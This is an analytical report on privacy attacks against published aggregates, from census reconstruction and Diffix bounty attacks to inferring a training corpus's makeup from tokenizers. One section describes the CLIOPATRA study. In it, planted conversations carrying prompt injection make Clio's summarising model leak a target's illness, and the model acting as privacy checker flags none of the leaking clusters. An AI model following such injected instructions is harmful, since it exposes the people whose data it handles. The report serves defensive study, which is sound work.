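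The last column is much harder to explain by chance. Suppose a block has nine White residents and one Asian resident. Without the Asian resident's answers, the tables would show only White residents, and anyone guessing her race from them would be wrong. A correct guess from the published tables is possible only because she filled in the form. Abowd and colleagues define a breach of confidentiality by comparing what can be inferred with and without one person's record. Differential privacy is based on the same comparison.

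The effect extends beyond the 3.4 million to about 23.8 million people who lived in blocks with fewer than 100 residents and whose answers differed from the most common one in their block. For them, guesses from the reconstruction were right more than half the time, and their accuracy was at least 32.6 percentage points higher than that of random guesses made in proportion to how common each answer was.

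### Inferences that survive protection

Francis (2022), in *A Note on the Misinterpretation of the US Census Re-identification Attack*, applied the same kind of guess to data protected by the Bureau's new method, differential privacy. Using only a person's address, he guessed that they had the most common race and ethnicity in their block. His guesses were better than those the Bureau had reported for its attack on the unprotected tables. Kenny and colleagues (2021), in *The use of differential privacy for census data and its impact on redistricting*, similarly found that names and addresses still predicted race well when combined with protected data. If such inferences count as breaches, the new method does not prevent them.

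Abowd and colleagues reply that such inferences are not breaches. In Lincoln County, West Virginia, 96.7% of residents described themselves as White in 2020, so anyone can guess a resident's race with high confidence. The guess would be just as good if that resident had never answered the census. Francis also thinks that census data should allow such inferences, and concludes that the Bureau's measure of privacy was too pessimistic. His criticism of the early national rates is convincing, but it does not apply to people whose race a majority-based guess gets wrong.

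A more serious problem with the later results is that the control groups did not use names. An attacker who links records to people knows their names, and a surname is often a good clue to ethnicity, so the control groups probably understate how well an attacker could guess without the reconstruction. Abowd and colleagues defend the omission on the grounds that their attack did not use names either. That makes the comparison a fair test of the tables, but the gap between 95% and 20% may exaggerate how much a real attacker would gain.

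Race is also often visible to neighbours. Abowd and colleagues point out that other census answers are more sensitive, such as whether a child is adopted or whether a same-sex couple is married. Their attack did not reconstruct households, so it does not show how many of these answers an attacker could recover.

### Are the reconstructions unique?

In *Database Reconstruction Is Not So Easy and Is Different from Reidentification*, Muralidhar and Domingo-Ferrer (2023) argue that many databases may fit the same statistics, an objection discussed earlier, and that a good reconstruction does not by itself identify anyone. They also argue that traditional methods can prevent reconstruction, and that the size of the areas for which an agency publishes exact counts matters more than its choice of method.

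The calculation for each block answers the first objection for 97 million people by proving that no other list fits. For the remaining two-thirds, several lists may fit, but they cannot differ by much. The objection about identification is correct and a good reason to report the two steps separately. The point about small areas is also consistent with the Bureau's results, since the solved blocks were much smaller than the rest.

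Dick and colleagues (2023), in *Confidence-ranked reconstruction of census microdata from published statistics*, tested a different attack, which is useful even when several lists of records fit the published statistics. They ran a randomised reconstruction many times and ranked the records it produced by how often they appeared. The top-ranked records were far more likely to be in the data than general knowledge of the population would explain. An attacker could therefore decide which records to trust without proving that any block had a unique solution.

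The study by Dick and colleagues gives the Bureau's conclusion some independent support but does not replicate its figures. The real records are confidential, so for the census the team used artificial records that the Bureau had released. The team was also hardly neutral about the remedy, differential privacy, since it included Cynthia Dwork, one of its inventors.

### How the 2020 system compared

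For 2020 the Bureau replaced swapping with a system based on differential privacy. The system adds noise to the counts, makes them consistent with one another, and builds a file of artificial records from them. The Bureau then computes the published tables from this file. Since the noise is already in the records, an attacker who rebuilds them from the tables gains almost nothing.

Abowd and colleagues applied this system to the 2010 answers and attacked the results. They did the same with two new versions of swapping, one that moved 5% of homes and one that moved 50%. The exposed people in this table are the same 3.4 million as before, and the attacker has census-quality data.

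| Protection | Reconstructed records that match the original answers | Guesses about exposed people that were right | Exposed people guessed correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swapping as used in 2010 | 91.9% | 95.2% | 68% |
| Swapping 5% of homes | 91.1% | 97.4% | 92% |
| Swapping 50% of homes | 62.6% | 77.9% | 47% |
| The 2020 system | 36.6% | 21.8% | 4% |

The 5% version did worse than the original because it did not concentrate swaps on small blocks. Even when half the homes in the country were swapped, the attacker's guesses about exposed people were right more than three-quarters of the time, and most of the statistics were far less accurate than under the 2020 system. Under that system, the attacker did about as well as someone guessing at random in proportion to how common each answer was in the block.

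The researchers also tried suppression, or leaving out small counts. Rules adapted from the 1980 census would have required them to withhold up to 87.7% of the block-level tables that states use to draw voting districts. Those rules did not include the further suppression needed to stop readers from working out a missing number by subtraction.

The test shows that the 2020 system stops this attack, though a better attack might recover more. Not everyone accepts that the 2020 statistics were accurate enough. Ruggles (2024), in *When Privacy Protection Goes Wrong*, argues that the 2020 programme failed. The low match rate for records does not show whether the statistics were accurate enough, because errors in individual blocks partly cancel in totals across blocks.

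### The dispute in 2026

On June 4, 2026, the US Department of Commerce banned the use of noise in everything the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis publish. Its order, *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026), makes "coarsening", such as rounding or combining groups, the preferred method and allows suppression only as a last resort. The Census Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026) explains that noise had led to concerns about accuracy and trust. The Bureau interprets the ban as covering record swapping and artificial data too, so it can no longer use either its 2010 method or its 2020 one for new products, though the published 2020 results stay as they are.

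Johnson and Bowen write in *Commerce’s Data Privacy Directive Could Weaken Tax Policy Analysis* that the order moves the Bureau closer to 1980 census standards, which the Bureau's own attack had helped show were insufficient. In *An American privacy emergency*, a post co-signed by other researchers, Dwork (2026) attributes the order to politics and expects it to result in less useful statistics, weaker protection, or both.

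Dwork also argues that coarsening can leak exact figures, using a county with two towns that each have one brewery and one bottling company. Publishing employment only for pairs of businesses seems to hide each one. But suppose, with invented numbers, that the published totals are:

- 17 employees at the two businesses in the first town, and 16 at the two in the second.
- 21 employees at the two breweries.
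- 19 employees at the two publicly owned businesses, which are the first town's brewery and the second town's bottler.

The county total is 33, so the two businesses that are not publicly owned have 14 employees between them. Adding the first town's 17 employees to the breweries' 21 gives 38, which counts the first town's brewery twice and each of those two businesses once. Subtracting 14 leaves 24, which is twice the brewery's size, so the brewery has 12 employees. A reader could work out the exact size of one business even though every published number covered at least two.

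Coarsening can protect people if the Bureau publishes few enough overlapping groups or drops most tables for small areas, but the published data would be less detailed. *Explaining Department Administrative Order “Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products”* (2026), by APDU, an association of public data users, reports that even critics of the 2020 methods have deep concerns about the order. It also reports that the one-year results of the American Community Survey, the Bureau's large annual survey, are delayed indefinitely. According to Hart's *Accuracy, Access, and Confidentiality* (2026), the Bureau's leaders said at a conference on August 2 that they were not discontinuing any data products.

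The Bureau had planned to use differential privacy again in 2030, but it now intends to publish a trial product in mid-2027 and ask for comments before settling its methods. Law360's *Trump Admin Floats Barring Many Noncitizens From Census* reports a proposal to drop the census questions on race and ethnicity, whose answers the 2010 attack inferred.

The main lawsuit is unlikely to settle whether the Bureau may add noise. In September 2025, two Florida political groups and other plaintiffs challenged the 2020 census over its use of differential privacy and imputation (estimating people whom the Bureau could not count directly). The court dismissed the suit in February 2026 because the plaintiffs had filed too late, according to the case history *Univ. of S. Florida College Republicans v. Lutnick*. Their new complaint shifted to a broader set of imputation methods, according to the *Intervenors’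 Motion to Dismiss Plaintiffs’ Third Amended Complaint* (2026). The court dismissed that complaint in July because the plaintiffs lacked standing, and they appealed to the Supreme Court. In its *Motion of the Federal Appellees to Affirm*, the Department of Justice asks the justices to uphold the dismissal and presents questions only about imputation and the late filing.

### From census blocks to documents

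A census is unusually well suited to this attack because every record has the same five columns, each with a short list of possible values. With two sexes, 38 age groups and 126 combinations of race and ethnicity, there are only 9,576 possible records for a person in a given block. Even a short document has vastly more possible texts, and no ordinary set of audit tables would determine which one is correct.

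The Bureau also published exhaustive tables. At 16 independent statistics per record, an auditor of EleutherAI's corpus of 200,000 documents would need 3.2 million answers to match the census attack, far more than any honest audit would request. But for the roughly 60 documents that the keyword search flagged, the auditor would need only about 960, which would fit in one detailed breakdown.

The attack applies most directly to document labels. Developers often store each document's source, date, language and topic, which work much like census columns. Suppose a developer releases tables of topics by country and week for a corpus of chatbot conversations. A small country in a quiet week is then like a small census block. If the table shows one conversation from Iceland that week, about debt, anyone who knows which Icelander used the chatbot learns that the person discussed debt. In the census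 attack, the purchased file of names and addresses provided this kind of outside knowledge.

A corpus has no fixed equivalent of the census block, so the questions the developer approves determine how small the groups get. As the groups shrink, the first people to end up in a group of one will usually be those who differ most from everyone else in the corpus, as they were in the census.

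## Attacks on systems that answer aggregate queries

An auditor who submits queries can choose the groups of records that would reveal the most, whereas the census attackers had only the tables the Bureau had already published. Several companies have built systems meant to answer such queries safely, and researchers have tried to break them.

### How Diffix protected its counts

Diffix is a commercial program that sits between an analyst and a private database. The German startup Aircloak developed it with the Max Planck Institute for Software Systems as an alternative to differential privacy. It added only a little noise to each answer and had no privacy budget, so analysts could ask as many questions as they liked.

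Gadotti, Houssiau and colleagues (2018), in *When the Signal is in the Noise*, explain how Diffix generated this noise. Suppose an analyst asks how many men aged 37 live in postcode 48828. For each of the three conditions (sex, age and postcode), Diffix adds two random numbers to the count, each with a standard deviation of 1. The sum of the six numbers has a standard deviation of about 2.4.

One of the two numbers, the static noise, depends only on the condition, so "aged 37" gets the same number in every question. An analyst who repeats a question gets the same answer and can't average the noise away. The other number, the dynamic noise, also depends on which people the question selects. According to the designers' paper, *Diffix-Birch* (2018), the dynamic noise is meant to stop differencing.

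Diffix also withheld counts below a threshold that varied around four, and it accepted only part of SQL, the standard language for database queries.

Aircloak advertised that the French data protection authority, the CNIL, had found that Diffix delivered "GDPR-level anonymity". Paul Francis, who designed Diffix and co-founded Aircloak, was more cautious in an interview with the CNIL's own staff, *We can achieve very good anonymity and still provide useful analytics* (Vallet, 2018). He said that he avoided the word "guarantee" because Diffix was too complex for a mathematical one, and that authorities like the CNIL lacked the time or expertise to fully certify such a general system. He thought that differential privacy led to tools of very little practical use, and that it was better to accept some uncertainty and fix faults as people found them.

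To find those faults, Aircloak offered prizes of up to $5,000. Between December 2017 and May 2018, 35 attackers requested accounts and sent more than 30 million queries. Two attacks succeeded.

### Rebuilding loan records

In *Linear Program Reconstruction in Practice*, Cohen and Nissim (2018) used linear programming to attack a real product. Nissim had helped prove the reconstruction theorems 15 years earlier.

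The attack needs counts over many random subsets of clients, which Diffix made hard to get. An analyst could select half of the clients by listing their client numbers, but Diffix added noise for each number on the list. The total noise therefore grew with the square root of the number of clients, which is enough to defeat the attack.

Cohen and Nissim got round this by selecting clients with a single arithmetic condition. One version doubled the client's number, raised the result to the power 0.7 and checked whether the third decimal digit was below 5. The count therefore included client 2744, whose result is 414.562, but not client 2745, whose result is 414.668. These digits split the clients roughly in half, though they are not truly random, and changing the constants gives a different split. The condition works like a hash function but uses only arithmetic that Diffix allowed.

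The target was a table of 827 real loans from a Czech bank. The attackers knew the client numbers and tried to learn which loans had a particular status. They attacked four groups, of 73, 110, 130 and 142 clients, using 3,500 queries for each group. The noise in the answers had a standard deviation of 4, less than half the square root of the number of clients in even the smallest group. The attack correctly determined whether each of the 455 loans had that status.

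The attack probably needed fewer questions than that. In simulations with 100 records and the same noise, 1,150 questions were enough for 95% accuracy and 2,050 for 99%. That is roughly 12 to 20 questions per record, close to the 16 statistics per person in the census attack.

Cohen and Nissim also simulated an attacker who didn't know which clients were in the database. Of 100 possible client numbers, 12 were present. The attack found 11 of them and made no false identifications.

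Aircloak responded by restricting arithmetic on any column in which most values each belong to only one person. *Reconstruction Attacks in Practice* (Cohen, Nikolov and colleagues, 2020) describes how a second team, Travis Dick, Matthew Joseph and Zachary Schutzman, defeated this rule in 2020, during Aircloak's next bounty programme. They attacked a table of taxi rides using the latitude of each pick-up. Diffix did not classify latitude as identifying, partly because many rides had a latitude of zero. But within a group of about 450 rides that the team selected by distance, every latitude was different, and the last digits were practically random.

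The team worked out with more than 95% accuracy whether passengers had paid by card or in cash. They also recovered about 90% of the table's social security numbers in full by attacking one digit at a time.

Aircloak then banned arithmetic inside rounding functions. The designers later released a simpler version, but *Diffix Elm* (2022) still considers a form of the attack that selects people by the characters in a random identifier. A developer who accepts ordinary Python has a harder job than Aircloak did, because Python includes all the functions that Aircloak removed. The developer's only protection is a person reading the code, who may not realise that an odd piece of arithmetic selects a random half of the corpus.

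### Noise that reveals the secret

Gadotti and colleagues used Diffix's noise itself to attack it. Suppose Bob is the only 37-year-old in postcode 48828, and an attacker wants to know whether he has HIV. The attacker asks for two counts:

- People in postcode 48828 who do not have HIV.
- People in postcode 48828 who do not have HIV and are not aged 37.

If Bob has HIV, neither count includes him, so both questions select the same people. If he doesn't, only the first count includes him. The true counts then differ by 1, but the noise hides that difference.

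But the dynamic noise depends on who is selected. If both questions select the same people, most of the noise is identical and cancels when the attacker subtracts one answer from the other. It doesn't cancel if the questions select different people, so the attacker can ignore the counts and look at how much the difference varies.

To see how much the difference varies, the attacker adds a condition such as "and not in postcode 10001" to the questions. The questions already cover only people in postcode 48828, so they select the same people as before, but Diffix adds new noise. The attacker repeats this with ten such conditions. Bob has HIV if the difference hardly changes, but not if it varies widely.

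Gadotti and colleagues built their own copy of Diffix from its published description and tested the attack on 1,000 people from each of four datasets.

| Data | Records | Facts the attacker knew about each person | Right when the attack gave an answer | Right among all people tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US census extract | 30,162 | 10 | 93.3% | 87.0% |
| Credit card applications | 690 | 15 | 97.0% | 97.0% |
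| Larger US census extract | 199,523 | 40 | 97.1% | 91.6% |
| Simulated phone records | 2,000,000 | 6 | 91.3% | 91.3% |

The attack worked just as well when the researchers replaced the secrets in one dataset with random values, which nobody could predict from other facts. The objection that critics raised against the first census results, that guessing might have worked as well, therefore does not apply to these results.

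The attack took a median of 304 questions per person. Another version needed at most 32 and was right 91.7% of the time, but it could target only 55.4% of people. A cap of 40 questions, like the one Rowstron suggested for yes-or-no answers, would not have stopped this version.

Aircloak acknowledged the weakness but said the conditions for exploiting it were "so rare as to be practically non-existent", according to a blog post from Imperial College London, where Gadotti worked. This was a reasonable reply to the first version of the attack, which needed some way to confirm that the known facts pointed to only one person and was only 64% to 69% accurate on the four datasets. The results in the table come from a later version that checks whether its conditions are met, and they show that these conditions are common.

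Aircloak proposed deleting any condition that had almost no effect on a query. In their conference slides *When the Signal is in the Noise*, Gadotti and Rocher objected that this left the main weakness in place and might add a new one. For example, if Diffix always deleted "not aged 15", an analyst could conclude that the database contained no 15-year-olds.

By 2021 Diffix had a different rule (Francis, 2021, *Specification of Diffix Dogwood*). It let analysts exclude a value only if the value was among the 200 most common in its column and at least ten people shared it. This removes most of the useless conditions, but each refusal still reveals that a value is uncommon.

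Differential privacy prevents an attacker from learning who is in a group from how the noise behaves, but Gadotti and colleagues doubted that it was practical for general use. They recommended adding other safeguards to systems like Diffix, such as requiring analysts to log in, watching for suspicious series of queries and charging for each query. Francis has since moved Diffix from Aircloak to a project called Open Diffix.

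### Recovering counts that a system withholds

Francis describes a method from the late 1970s, called a tracker, for working out a withheld count from larger ones. Suppose a corpus has 200,000 documents, 120,000 of them in English, and an auditor wants to know how many have a certain username as their signature. The true answer is one, an English document, so the system refuses to give it. The auditor asks for these counts instead:

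| Documents that are | Count |
|---|---|
| In English | 120,000 |
| Not in English | 80,000 |
| In English, or signed with the username | 120,000 |
| Not in English, or signed with the username | 80,001 |

The first two counts add up to 200,000, and the last two to 200,001. The last two count the signed document twice and every other document once, so the difference of 1 is the count that the system withheld. If the auditor asks the same four questions for total words instead of counts, the difference is the document's length.

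Diffix defended against trackers by banning "or" and adding noise. It also had to vary the threshold below which it withheld counts. If a system always withholds counts below three, someone who knows that a group has either two or three members can learn from a published count that the third member exists.

Diffix also merged small groups into a single row, which it published only if the merged group was large enough. Merging can't help when only one group is small and readers know the total, as in Anthropic's example of the one conversation with high frustration. In that case, the developer has to withhold a second group or make the published figures less exact.

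### Searching Google Books for snippets

Google Books shows how well limits on output can work without added noise. Google scanned millions of books, many still in copyright, and let anyone search the full text. For most of these books, searchers saw only snippets, each about an eighth of a page. The Authors Guild sued, and in *Authors Guild v. Google* (2015) a federal appeals court considered how much of a book someone could collect from snippets.

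The law firm Banner Witcoff lists several limits that Google had set. A search term produced at most three snippets from a book and one from a page. Google also permanently blocked one snippet on every page and one page in every ten. It showed no snippets from books such as dictionaries and cookbooks, where a single snippet might be all the reader needed.

Repeating a search on Google Books returned no new snippets, but Weintraub's *When Copying is Not Copyright Infringement* notes that searching for different words did. Lawyers for the authors suing Google therefore hired researchers to search the authors' books for one word after another over several weeks. According to the ruling, the researchers recovered no more than 16% of any book, mostly in scattered pieces. The court found Google's use fair. The U.S. Copyright Office quotes the court's description of the collected snippets as "cumbersome,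 disjointed, and incomplete".

The 16% depends partly on how long the researchers kept searching. Google permanently blocks about 21% of a book, so more searching could in principle reveal up to 79%. In a 300-page book, 16% is 384 snippets, which takes at least 128 searches. Seeing all the unblocked text would take at least 630. That many searches would be tedious for a person, but a program could run them easily unless Google detected and stopped it.

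The court was also deciding whether snippets could replace the book, which scattered fragments can't do. A developer faces a different question, because one snippet from a private conversation may contain a diagnosis. The share of text that someone can recover is a reasonable measure of harm for a corpus of published novels, but for a corpus of conversations it could be close to zero while the harm to one person is serious.

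### Clio: summaries written by language models

Some aggregate answers are now written summaries instead of numbers. Anthropic developed a system called Clio, since renamed Anthropic Insights, to study how people use Claude without having staff read their conversations. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe how it works:

1. **Extraction.** A model reads each conversation and answers a question about it, such as what the user wanted. Its instructions tell it to leave out private information.
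2. **Clustering.** The system converts each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then groups similar answers into clusters.
3. **Minimum size.** The system discards any cluster with too few conversations or too few user accounts.
4. **Summary.** Another model reads a sample of the answers in each cluster and writes a title and a short description, again without private information.
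5. **Check.** A model rates each description for privacy and removes those that fail.

Tamkin and colleagues say that formal guarantees such as differential privacy are difficult to apply to such detailed text. They rely instead on several layers of protection, hoping that one will catch what another misses. In their own test on 5,000 conversations, they found no private information in the final descriptions. Their definition of private information included facts about small groups, such as a village of 100 people or a business of 15.

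This test measured accidental leaks from ordinary conversations. It did not include anyone trying to make the system fail.

### CLIOPATRA

*CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) tests an attack on Clio in which an outsider who knows a little about a person plants conversations in the data to be analysed. The planted conversations resemble the target's, so Clio tends to put them in the same cluster. They count towards the minimum cluster size, so the cluster can meet it even if the target's conversation is the only genuine one. They also contain instructions to Clio's models (prompt injection) that lead the summarising model to reveal the target's illness. The attacker then looks for the illness in the cluster's published description.

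The researchers attacked a local copy of Anthropic's system, not the live one. They ran the copy on 1,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats with AI models, and added one invented medical conversation at a time as the target. They used 100 targets, each with one of 47 diseases. The attacker knew the person's age, gender and one symptom. A language model given only those facts and the list of diseases guessed the right disease 22% of the time.

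They ran Clio with models from four families. An attacker could either guess whenever the description revealed nothing, or decline to answer.

| Result | Qwen | Gemma | LLaMA | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target landed in the same cluster as the planted conversations | 89% | 46% | 52% | 43% |
| Disease identified, including lucky guesses | 71% | 37% | 37% | 34% |
| Attacker gave an answer without guessing | 65% | 19% | 20% | 17% |
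| Precision: share of those answers that were right | 98.4% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The paper reports that the attack can extract a medical history in up to 65% of cases, but that figure is for Qwen. With Claude, the model family that Clio's instructions were written for, the attacker named the correct disease for 34 of the 100 conversations. The attacker extracted the disease in 17 of these and guessed correctly in the other 17. Using a language model to interpret the descriptions raised the success rate to 39%.

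The high precision makes the attack more worrying, because the attacker knows when it has worked. But the sample is small, and 17 right answers out of 17 would not be surprising even if the true precision were only about 85%.

The attack becomes much less effective as the dataset grows, because the target's conversation is less likely to be grouped with the planted ones. In a second set of tests with Claude models, where the attacker knew five symptoms instead of one, the attack extracted the disease from 26% of targets among 1,000 conversations, 8% among 10,000 and 2% among 100,000. Every answer was still right, but at the largest size the attack exposed about two people. Annamalai and colleagues argue that even a few certain exposures are a serious breach. Their argument is fair for a system that promises privacy to everyone, although 2% is a better guide than 65% to one person's risk in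 a large dataset.

In another test, the attacker recovered a secret access key from 56 of 100 invented programming conversations. This setup favoured the attacker, because each conversation told the model to reproduce the key exactly. In the other 44, the first step, extraction, had already removed the key, so later steps couldn't reveal it.

The attacker extracted the disease from 163 clusters across the four families, and the model used as an automatic check flagged none of them. It gave more than half the highest privacy rating, often because the descriptions contained no names or places. Using a stronger Claude model as the checker made no difference. The researchers also made a version that disguised the leak as an ordinary topic. With Claude models, this version worked almost as often as the original, and only about 15% of its descriptions mentioned the target's age, gender or symptoms.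 A human reviewer would probably catch many of the original descriptions but might well miss the disguised ones.

Differential privacy worked better, even at settings that guarantee very little. The researchers tested URANIA, a system similar to Clio that adds noise when choosing keywords for its descriptions. With Claude models, precision fell from 100% to 65% at ε = 50 and to 48% at ε = 25. The noise sometimes puts an unrelated disease in a description, so the attacker cannot be sure. It also makes the descriptions less useful to honest readers. The protection covers single conversations rather than everything one person has written.

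Systems that sort conversations into fixed categories are less exposed to this kind of attack. Annamalai and colleagues describe an OpenAI system that uses predefined labels and publishes only results that cover at least 100 users. A planted instruction can't make such a system write out a diagnosis. But planted conversations could still push a small group over the minimum, and an attacker who knows how many they planted can subtract them. The researchers think the OpenAI system and similar ones at Microsoft and Google are vulnerable, but haven't tested them.

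### The 2026 pilot and its privacy audit

In a pilot that Anthropic (2026) reported in August, the outside researchers used the renamed Clio. They came from groups at Stanford and Oxford, and from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Each study covered about 250,000 conversations from April and May.

The researchers wrote the questions, and Claude answered them for every conversation. Anthropic's staff helped adapt the questions for the system, and its legal and privacy teams reviewed the final versions. The researchers first tried their questions on WildChat, where they could compare the results with the conversations. This is the mock-data stage of an audit, and it had a similar weakness. WildChat contains more casual and creative chats than Claude's real traffic, so some questions that worked well in the trial produced misleading categories on the real data. The researchers couldn't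 read the real conversations to find out why.

Staff read every cluster description from each run before releasing it. According to Anthropic's appendix, they removed or edited 1.9% of the clusters for Stanford, 3.3% for Oxford and 1.8% for METR. The Oxford figure excludes one question. Anthropic withheld all of that question's results because it suspected that poor wording had made them misleading.

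Anthropic then asked the AI Security and Privacy Lab at Imperial College London to attack the results. The lab had two weeks, the clusters Anthropic planned to publish, a description of the threats Anthropic wanted to prevent, and $1,000 of Claude credit. Narrowing a cluster to twenty identifiable people, rather than one, could count as a success if the subject was sensitive, such as ending a relationship, but would matter less if the subject was swimming.

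The lab did not reidentify anyone, but it linked one cluster, with high confidence, to a popular open-source software project because the cluster's description had kept some of the tool's distinctive wording. Anthropic does not count this as a privacy violation, since many unrelated people used the tool and the link identified none of them. It still plans to raise the minimum cluster size substantially and change how the system writes descriptions.

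The finding matters more for a training corpus. If a description can keep enough wording to identify a software tool, it may also keep enough to identify a website or a commercial dataset. A competitor could then learn which source the developer had used, though no individual would be exposed.

### Are planted conversations a realistic threat?

Anthropic considered an attack using planted conversations and judged it "possible, but so difficult that it is far out of proportion to the reward". It publishes the dates of a study's sample only afterwards, so an outsider wouldn't know when to plant conversations or what question the study would address. The planted conversations would also have to be included in a random sample of a very large amount of traffic, form a large enough cluster, and pass both automated and human review.

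Annamalai and colleagues reply that in outside studies, the researchers and their acquaintances do know the questions and dates. Publishing the descriptions lets an attacker collect the result. Annamalai and colleagues accept that an attack might take millions of conversations, but they cite Anthropic's own September 2026 threat report as evidence that malicious actors already operate on that scale. Tamkin and colleagues also describe a network of automated accounts that used Claude to produce spam. Anthropic found and banned the network with Clio's help, which shows that attackers can create many accounts and that Anthropic sometimes catches them.

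Random sampling is Anthropic's best argument. Suppose a study draws 250,000 conversations from 100 million (both numbers are invented). An attacker would need to plant about 20,000 conversations to get 50 into the sample, which may be affordable. But the target's own conversation has only a 1 in 400 chance of being sampled, and planting more conversations wouldn't raise that chance. An attack on one chosen person would therefore almost always fail, even with inside knowledge of the study.

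A training corpus may not have this protection, because an auditor's query usually covers the whole corpus. If the developer collects training text from the web, anyone can plant documents by publishing them beforehand. Someone who does this could later become an auditor and choose a query that suits the planted documents. A simple count can't follow instructions hidden in those documents, but they can still help a small group meet a minimum size requirement.

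CLIOPATRA and the Imperial audit tested different things, so their results do not conflict. CLIOPATRA attacked a copy of Clio and showed that all of Clio's automated layers can fail together when someone plants the right conversations. It can't show how often such an attack would succeed against Anthropic's real traffic, account controls and human reviewers. The audit showed that a capable team could not identify anyone from three published sets of results in two weeks. But the team received those results after the conversations had been collected, so it could not plant any. The audit therefore provides little evidence about a release that someone has tampered with.

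The length of an audit also matters. Diffix's first bounty programme ran for six months and produced only two successful attacks, and the 2020 programme produced another after Aircloak had fixed the first faults.

A more informative test would let the auditors plant conversations from their own accounts before a real study, alongside targets they had invented. Anthropic could guarantee that the sample included the targets, so that the test measured the other defences rather than the chance of being sampled. No real user's secrets would be at risk, and the reviewers would not know which clusters to suspect.

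## What aggregates reveal about a developer's choices

The Imperial team identified no individual in Anthropic's results, but it recognised a software tool. A developer can protect every person in a corpus and still reveal how it built the corpus, including which sources it used, how much it took from each, when it stopped collecting and what it filtered out.

### Why hiding records does not hide the recipe

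Suppose a corpus holds ten billion documents and 30% of them are computer code. An auditor asks for the number of code documents, and the developer answers using the Laplace mechanism with ε = 1. The added noise usually changes the true count of three billion by no more than 3. Dividing the noisy count by ten billion then gives the share of code with an error of less than a ten-millionth of a percentage point.

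The noise hides any one document but barely changes the share, because one document has almost no effect on it. To blur the share by one percentage point, the noise would have to reach 100 million documents, which means an ε of about 0.00000003. That much noise would make counts of anything rare useless.

Answering from a random sample doesn't hide the share of code either. A sample of 10,000 documents is a millionth of the corpus, so it protects nearly every record from reconstruction by leaving it out. But the sample's share of code will be within about 0.9 percentage points of the true share 95% of the time.

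A developer that refuses to release any numbers can still reveal the share through yes-or-no answers:

| Is the share of code above | Answer | Range left |
|---|---|---|
| 50%? | No | 0 to 50% |
| 25%? | Yes | 25 to 50% |
| 37.5%? | No | 25 to 37.5% |
| 31.25%? | No | 25 to 31.25% |
| 28.13%? | Yes | 28.13 to 31.25% |
| 29.69%? | Yes | 29.69 to 31.25% |
| 30.47%? | No | 29.69 to 30.47% |

Seven answers about a source narrow the range to less than one percentage point, so a session of 40 answers, the number Rowstron suggested, would cover five sources.

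Filters are just as easy to find. Suppose a developer discards every web page shorter than some number of words, and the auditor guesses that the cut-off is below 1,000. The auditor can ask whether the corpus contains more than a thousand pages shorter than 500 words, then keep halving the range to find the cut-off in about ten queries. This works because web pages of every length are plentiful, so a sudden absence of short ones can only come from a filter. Noise of a few documents doesn't change the result.

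### Choices inferred from indirect evidence

Property inference, which means finding out a fact about the corpus as a whole, often amounts to estimating a proportion. Let *P*(*x*) be 1 if document *x* has some property, such as being code, and 0 if it doesn't. The target is then

*r* = (*P*(*x*₁) + *P*(*x*₂) + … + *P*(*x*ₙ)) ÷ *n*.

An auditor with approved aggregate queries can ask for *r* directly. Researchers without such access have had to infer it from things developers release for other reasons. Two of the best-known results came from a tokenizer and a copyright filter.

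A tokenizer is the program that splits text into tokens before a language model reads it. Most developers build theirs with byte-pair encoding. This method starts with single bytes, which in English are mostly letters, and finds the adjacent pair that occurs most often in a sample of text. It merges that pair into a new token, then repeats both steps many thousands of times. The result is an ordered list of merges, which many developers publish.

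*Data Mixture Inference* (2024) showed that the order of the list gives away the mixture of text in the sample. Each merge reveals that one pair was at least as common as every other pair at that point. Suppose, with invented numbers, that three pairs occur this often in every 1,000 characters:

| Pair | In English | In code |
|---|---|---|
| "th" | 30 | 5 |
| Two spaces | 0 | 40 |
| "ou" | 13 | 3 |

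Let *x* be the share of code in the sample. If the tokenizer merged "th" before the two spaces, then 30(1 − *x*) + 5*x* is at least 40*x*, so *x* is at most 46%. If it merged the two spaces before "ou", then 40*x* is at least 13(1 − *x*) + 3*x*, so *x* is at least 26%. These two comparisons narrow the share to a range of 20 percentage points. A real list provides thousands of comparisons, and the attack combines them by linear programming, the same method that recovers records from counts.

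In tests on tokenizers with known data mixtures, the attack recovered the proportions with high precision. It estimated that 39% of the data behind GPT-4o's tokenizer was in languages other than English, and 47% of the data behind Mistral NeMo's. For the tokenizers of GPT-3.5 and Claude, it estimated that about 60% of the data was code. These figures describe the sample used to train each tokenizer, and a developer may train the model on a different mixture. The figures are also dated, since newer models have replaced all four.

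The method still matters for audits because each merge in effect compares two aggregate counts and shows which pair is more common. An auditor who asked for a ranking of common words would get much the same information. Such a ranking puts no person's document at risk, so a reviewer who looks only for personal data would probably approve it.

Keeping the tokenizer secret gives only partial protection. In *Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems*, Debenedetti, Severi and colleagues (2023) recovered GPT-2's list of tokens from the model's answers alone. They stated a fact at the start of a prompt, repeated a string many times, and then asked for the fact. A model can read only a fixed number of tokens, so it could answer only if the repeated string used few of them, which showed whether the string was a single token. Recovering the full list took about 820 million queries, too many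 for most attackers. But the list contained individual Reddit usernames, a strong clue to where some of the training text came from.

Debenedetti and colleagues also worked out when GitHub had last collected training data for Copilot, its coding assistant. Copilot had a filter that blocked output resembling its training data, so any code it produced with the filter on was probably not in that data. The researchers tested whether Copilot would reproduce changes made at different dates to tqdm, a popular programming library. It could always reproduce changes made after October 2021, so they concluded that collection had ended around then. Other OpenAI models of the period had the same cut-off.

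The filter was imprecise and Copilot also reproduced some older changes, so individual results were unreliable, but the pattern over time was still clear. Every piece of code in the test was public, so the attack exposed nobody's private text. It combined many membership results to infer the cut-off date of the developer's training data. An auditor with yes-or-no queries could find that date much faster. If the cut-off lies within a given five-year period, six questions about whether the corpus contains pages from after a particular month are enough to find the month.

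An outsider can also test how aggressively a developer removes near-duplicates. Debenedetti and colleagues point out that someone can plant pairs of documents with different degrees of similarity and see which pairs survive. In an audit, the outsider could use a different invented word for each degree of similarity and later ask how many documents contain each word. With 50 pairs per word, the count would be about 100 if the developer kept both copies and about 50 if it removed one from each pair. Noise of scale 1 would not hide the difference.

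### Estimating proportions from the finished model

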